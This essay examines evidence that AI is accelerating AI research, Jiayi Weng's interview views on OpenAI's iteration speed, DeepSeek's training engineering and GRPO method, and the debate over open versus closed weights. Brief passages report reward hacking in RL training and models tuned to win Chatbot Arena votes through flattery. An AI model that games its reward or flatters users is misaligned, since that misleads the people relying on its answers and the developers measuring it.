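The best outside evidence on how much this speeds up research comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results: Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

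METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the overall interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

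Anthropic's own August report was more cautious, describing research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of public models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

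These findings give Jiayi Weng's argument some support, since agents that write code and set up experiments let a lab test more ideas in a week. But they don't separate the effect of running more tests from the effect of having better ideas, and they come from Anthropic, whose infrastructure he has never worked on. Thomas Kwa of METR also argues that the gains from faster coding are limited, though some of his colleagues dispute his analysis. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work that is just as necessary, even instant coding can at most double what they get done. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, perhaps because AI is starting to do the other work too.

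## How he compares OpenAI with DeepSeek and other labs

Jiayi Weng knows OpenAI's competitors only from the outside and says little about them. When the host of the WhynotTV Podcast asked whether competition from xAI, Anthropic or the Chinese labs affected daily work at OpenAI, Weng said "Not really," except for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had claimed on Twitter that it iterated very fast. Many people at OpenAI took this as a warning because they were iterating a little more slowly than other labs. Weng gives this as a reason for rebuilding the infrastructure.

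Weng names no Chinese lab other than DeepSeek in the discussion and doesn't compare Chinese and American AI more broadly. Several of the more quotable remarks about rivals came from the host, and Weng's replies were often narrower.

| What the host suggested | What Weng replied |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's infrastructure is very good, and OpenAI doesn't care which model ranks higher | OpenAI hasn't done anything specifically for LMSys "for a long time" |
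| OpenAI really cares about iteration speed and success rate | "Yes" |
| Start-ups are faster because they have less code, communicate cheaply and serve one use | Yes, but OpenAI has to weigh many uses at once |
| Meta's Llama can't match GPT because it has too many bugs | "Maybe. I don't know," though that would be his guess |

In *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview*, Li attributes the praise of DeepSeek's infrastructure to Weng, but in the transcript the host says it. Weng cites only DeepSeek's public claim. His account is good evidence of the alarm inside OpenAI but much weaker evidence of DeepSeek's actual speed.

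LMSys is the group behind Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Weng's reply implies that OpenAI once tuned models to do well there. Dropping that practice makes sense, since flattery can win votes.

Weng said OpenAI was "definitely not" the fastest lab in the world. He thinks a team that left to found a start-up would iterate much faster. An engineer at a start-up who changes how the model calls a search tool has one product to check, while the same change at OpenAI might affect ChatGPT, Codex and thousands of business customers. The host pointed out that every growing company would then slow down, and Weng agreed that what matters is how much each one slows down. DeepSeek was founded only in 2023, so by this reasoning its speed may be due as much to its age and size as to its methods.

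### What DeepSeek has published

DeepSeek's papers describe its software in detail, but not how many experiments it runs in a week. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers V3, which DeepSeek released a month before its better-known reasoning model, R1. The company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using a "lightweight" framework that its engineers wrote from scratch.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), because it sends the token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts. The experts are on different machines, so without careful scheduling the chips would spend about as long exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, sends the data for one batch while the chips compute on another. If a step needs one second of computing and one second of data exchange, overlapping them cuts it from two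 seconds to about one.

The engineers also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the products, which led to errors of nearly 2% in one test. They fixed this by moving the running totals to more precise registers after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

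This is the kind of silent fault that Weng worries about. MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had a similar problem in 2025 while training its M1 model with RL. The reward did not rise. The code that generated answers and the code that trained on them gave different probabilities for the same words, when the probabilities should have matched. RL methods such as PPO compare a word's probability before and after an update, so if the generator computes 0.50 and the trainer computes 0.40, the model seems to have changed before any update. MiniMax traced the fault to the model's last layer and fixed it by using 32-bit numbers there.

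Infrastructure was only part of DeepSeek's progress, however. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company also describes a simpler way to do RL. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks them against the known solution or runs the code against test cases. The algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer's reward *r* with the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

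Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. PPO normally needs a second network to estimate how well the model should do, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

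With this method, an early version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they are prone to reward hacking, the problem Weng's team had with ChatGPT in 2022. It still needed them for general helpfulness, but it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. Better rewards and a simpler algorithm clearly helped, which counts against Weng's remark that everything except bugs and iteration is unimportant.

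The famous $5.576 million cost of training DeepSeek's V3 is a poor measure of iteration because it leaves out the earlier research and trial experiments, which one would need to count. It covers only the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's training, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. An outside estimate put DeepSeek's whole stock at more than 50,000 chips of the same generation as the 2,048 that trained V3.

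DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋), gave better evidence of speed when he said in 2024 that anyone there with an idea could use the training cluster without approval. He also reportedly reads papers, writes code and joins group discussions like his researchers, which is how Weng thinks leaders should behave. Liang has reasons to flatter his company, but DeepSeek published the code for DualPipe and several other parts of its system in February 2025, so outsiders can at least check the quality of the engineering.

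### Where Chinese models stood in late 2026

By December 2026 the leading open-weight model came from Moonshot, another Chinese lab, rather than DeepSeek. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a proprietary model on public sale first matched each major open-weight model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, compared with 95 days for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 at their releases.

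On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps could be longer.

Other estimates of the gap differ somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model for questions they have seen.

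The order of the models also depends on which tests are used. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points on an index of ten tests. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 53. The two were level on the index Raschka used, which also comes from Artificial Analysis.

None of these rankings measures iteration speed. Suppose one lab's model scores 300 and gains 10 points a month, while another's scores 270 and gains 15. The first lab stays ahead for six months. The rate of improvement is also an imperfect guide to iteration speed, because a lab with more chips can gain more from each experiment, and a lab that is behind can copy what already works. So Kimi's lead over DeepSeek doesn't show that DeepSeek has slowed down, and Claude's lead over both doesn't show that Anthropic iterates faster than either.

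### The case for closed models

Before joining OpenAI, Weng gave away his RL tools and, according to the WhynotTV Podcast's chapter list, put his homework online while at Tsinghua. The host asked whether working for a company that keeps its best models closed conflicted with that history. Weng said he still loved open source and would try to take part if OpenAI had something to release, but that the company had to survive.

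Weng argues that training the best models takes a great deal of money, and that some competitors only want to make money. If the leading lab published its best model, a competitor could train it a little further, keep the result closed and take the lab's customers. The lab would then struggle to raise funds for its next experiments. He concludes that OpenAI has to stay closed, even if its own people want AI to benefit everyone.

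The host objected that OpenAI had started out promising that benefit. Weng divided the promise into two tasks, building AGI and sharing it. He has defined AGI as AI that can do 80% or 90% of the tasks he considers meaningful, and he thinks the way to share it is to make products as cheap as possible. Anyone can use ChatGPT for free, including its voice mode, but most people wouldn't know how to use raw model weights.

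The host then said secrecy might make sense if AGI were very close, but that in a long race, openness could bring in outside help and get OpenAI there sooner. Weng paused, then accepted that a lab could publish its work, learn from the community and build a better AGI, but again raised the possibility of a competitor taking the work and closing it.

The host asked Weng what he would do if OpenAI had unlimited resources. Weng said he would be very happy to publish the RL infrastructure from the past two or three years. When John Schulman once asked him about doing this, Weng thought it was a bad idea for the company.

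His reasons are commercial throughout. A common argument for keeping weights closed is that criminals could misuse them, and he doesn't make it.

### Does DeepSeek refute him?

UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* quotes Liang as saying that any advantage from closed AI is "short-lived" because OpenAI's secrecy won't stop others from catching up. In an earlier interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he argued that neither big companies nor start-ups could quickly build an overwhelming technical lead. He sees DeepSeek's lasting value in its team, which is hard to reconcile with Weng's view that a healthy company can replace anyone.

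The gaps Raschka measured suggest Liang is right that a lead doesn't last. But a lead of a few months can still be worth a lot of money. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because by the time they make a task much cheaper, the best closed models can do more valuable tasks, and people keep paying for those.

DeepSeek's example weakens Weng's argument less than it seems to, because the hedge fund High-Flyer funded the lab, which had no plans to raise money elsewhere. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, stressed innovation without immediate profit in both of his interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Unlike OpenAI, a lab like that can give away its best model without frightening investors.

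Moonshot is a harder case for Weng because it depends on outside investors. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and published the weights 12 days later. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that giving away Kimi K3 allows the model to spread far beyond Moonshot's own computers. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told AI Proem that Chinese labs also use openness to win attention and recruit talent. These benefits matter most to a lab that is behind and little known. Weng was talking about the leading lab, which has more customers to lose, so openness could be right for Moonshot but wrong for OpenAI.

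Weng's argument explains why OpenAI shouldn't give competitors its best model, but staying closed doesn't stop them from taking its customers with open models of their own. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared in July. DeepSeek accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer can switch to a DeepSeek model and keep using Codex.

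His contrast between a finished product and a useless file is also weaker when a model's weights are open. Most people can't run a large model themselves, but other companies can run it for them and compete on price. That competition may do as much to make AI cheap as a free version of ChatGPT does.

In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two days before it released the stronger GPT-5. This is consistent with Weng's position, because he only rules out giving away the best model. When the host asked whether DeepSeek's open weights had made OpenAI reconsider internally, Weng said "Yes", without giving details. The reconsideration had limits, since Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded to Kimi K3 by warning that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

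OpenAI did not publish its RL infrastructure with those models. If Weng is right that iteration speed matters most, that infrastructure could help a competitor more than the weights of a second-best model would. But he also says there is "no black magic" at OpenAI, just simple things done properly. If so, a good team could build much of the infrastructure itself, as DeepSeek seems to have done.
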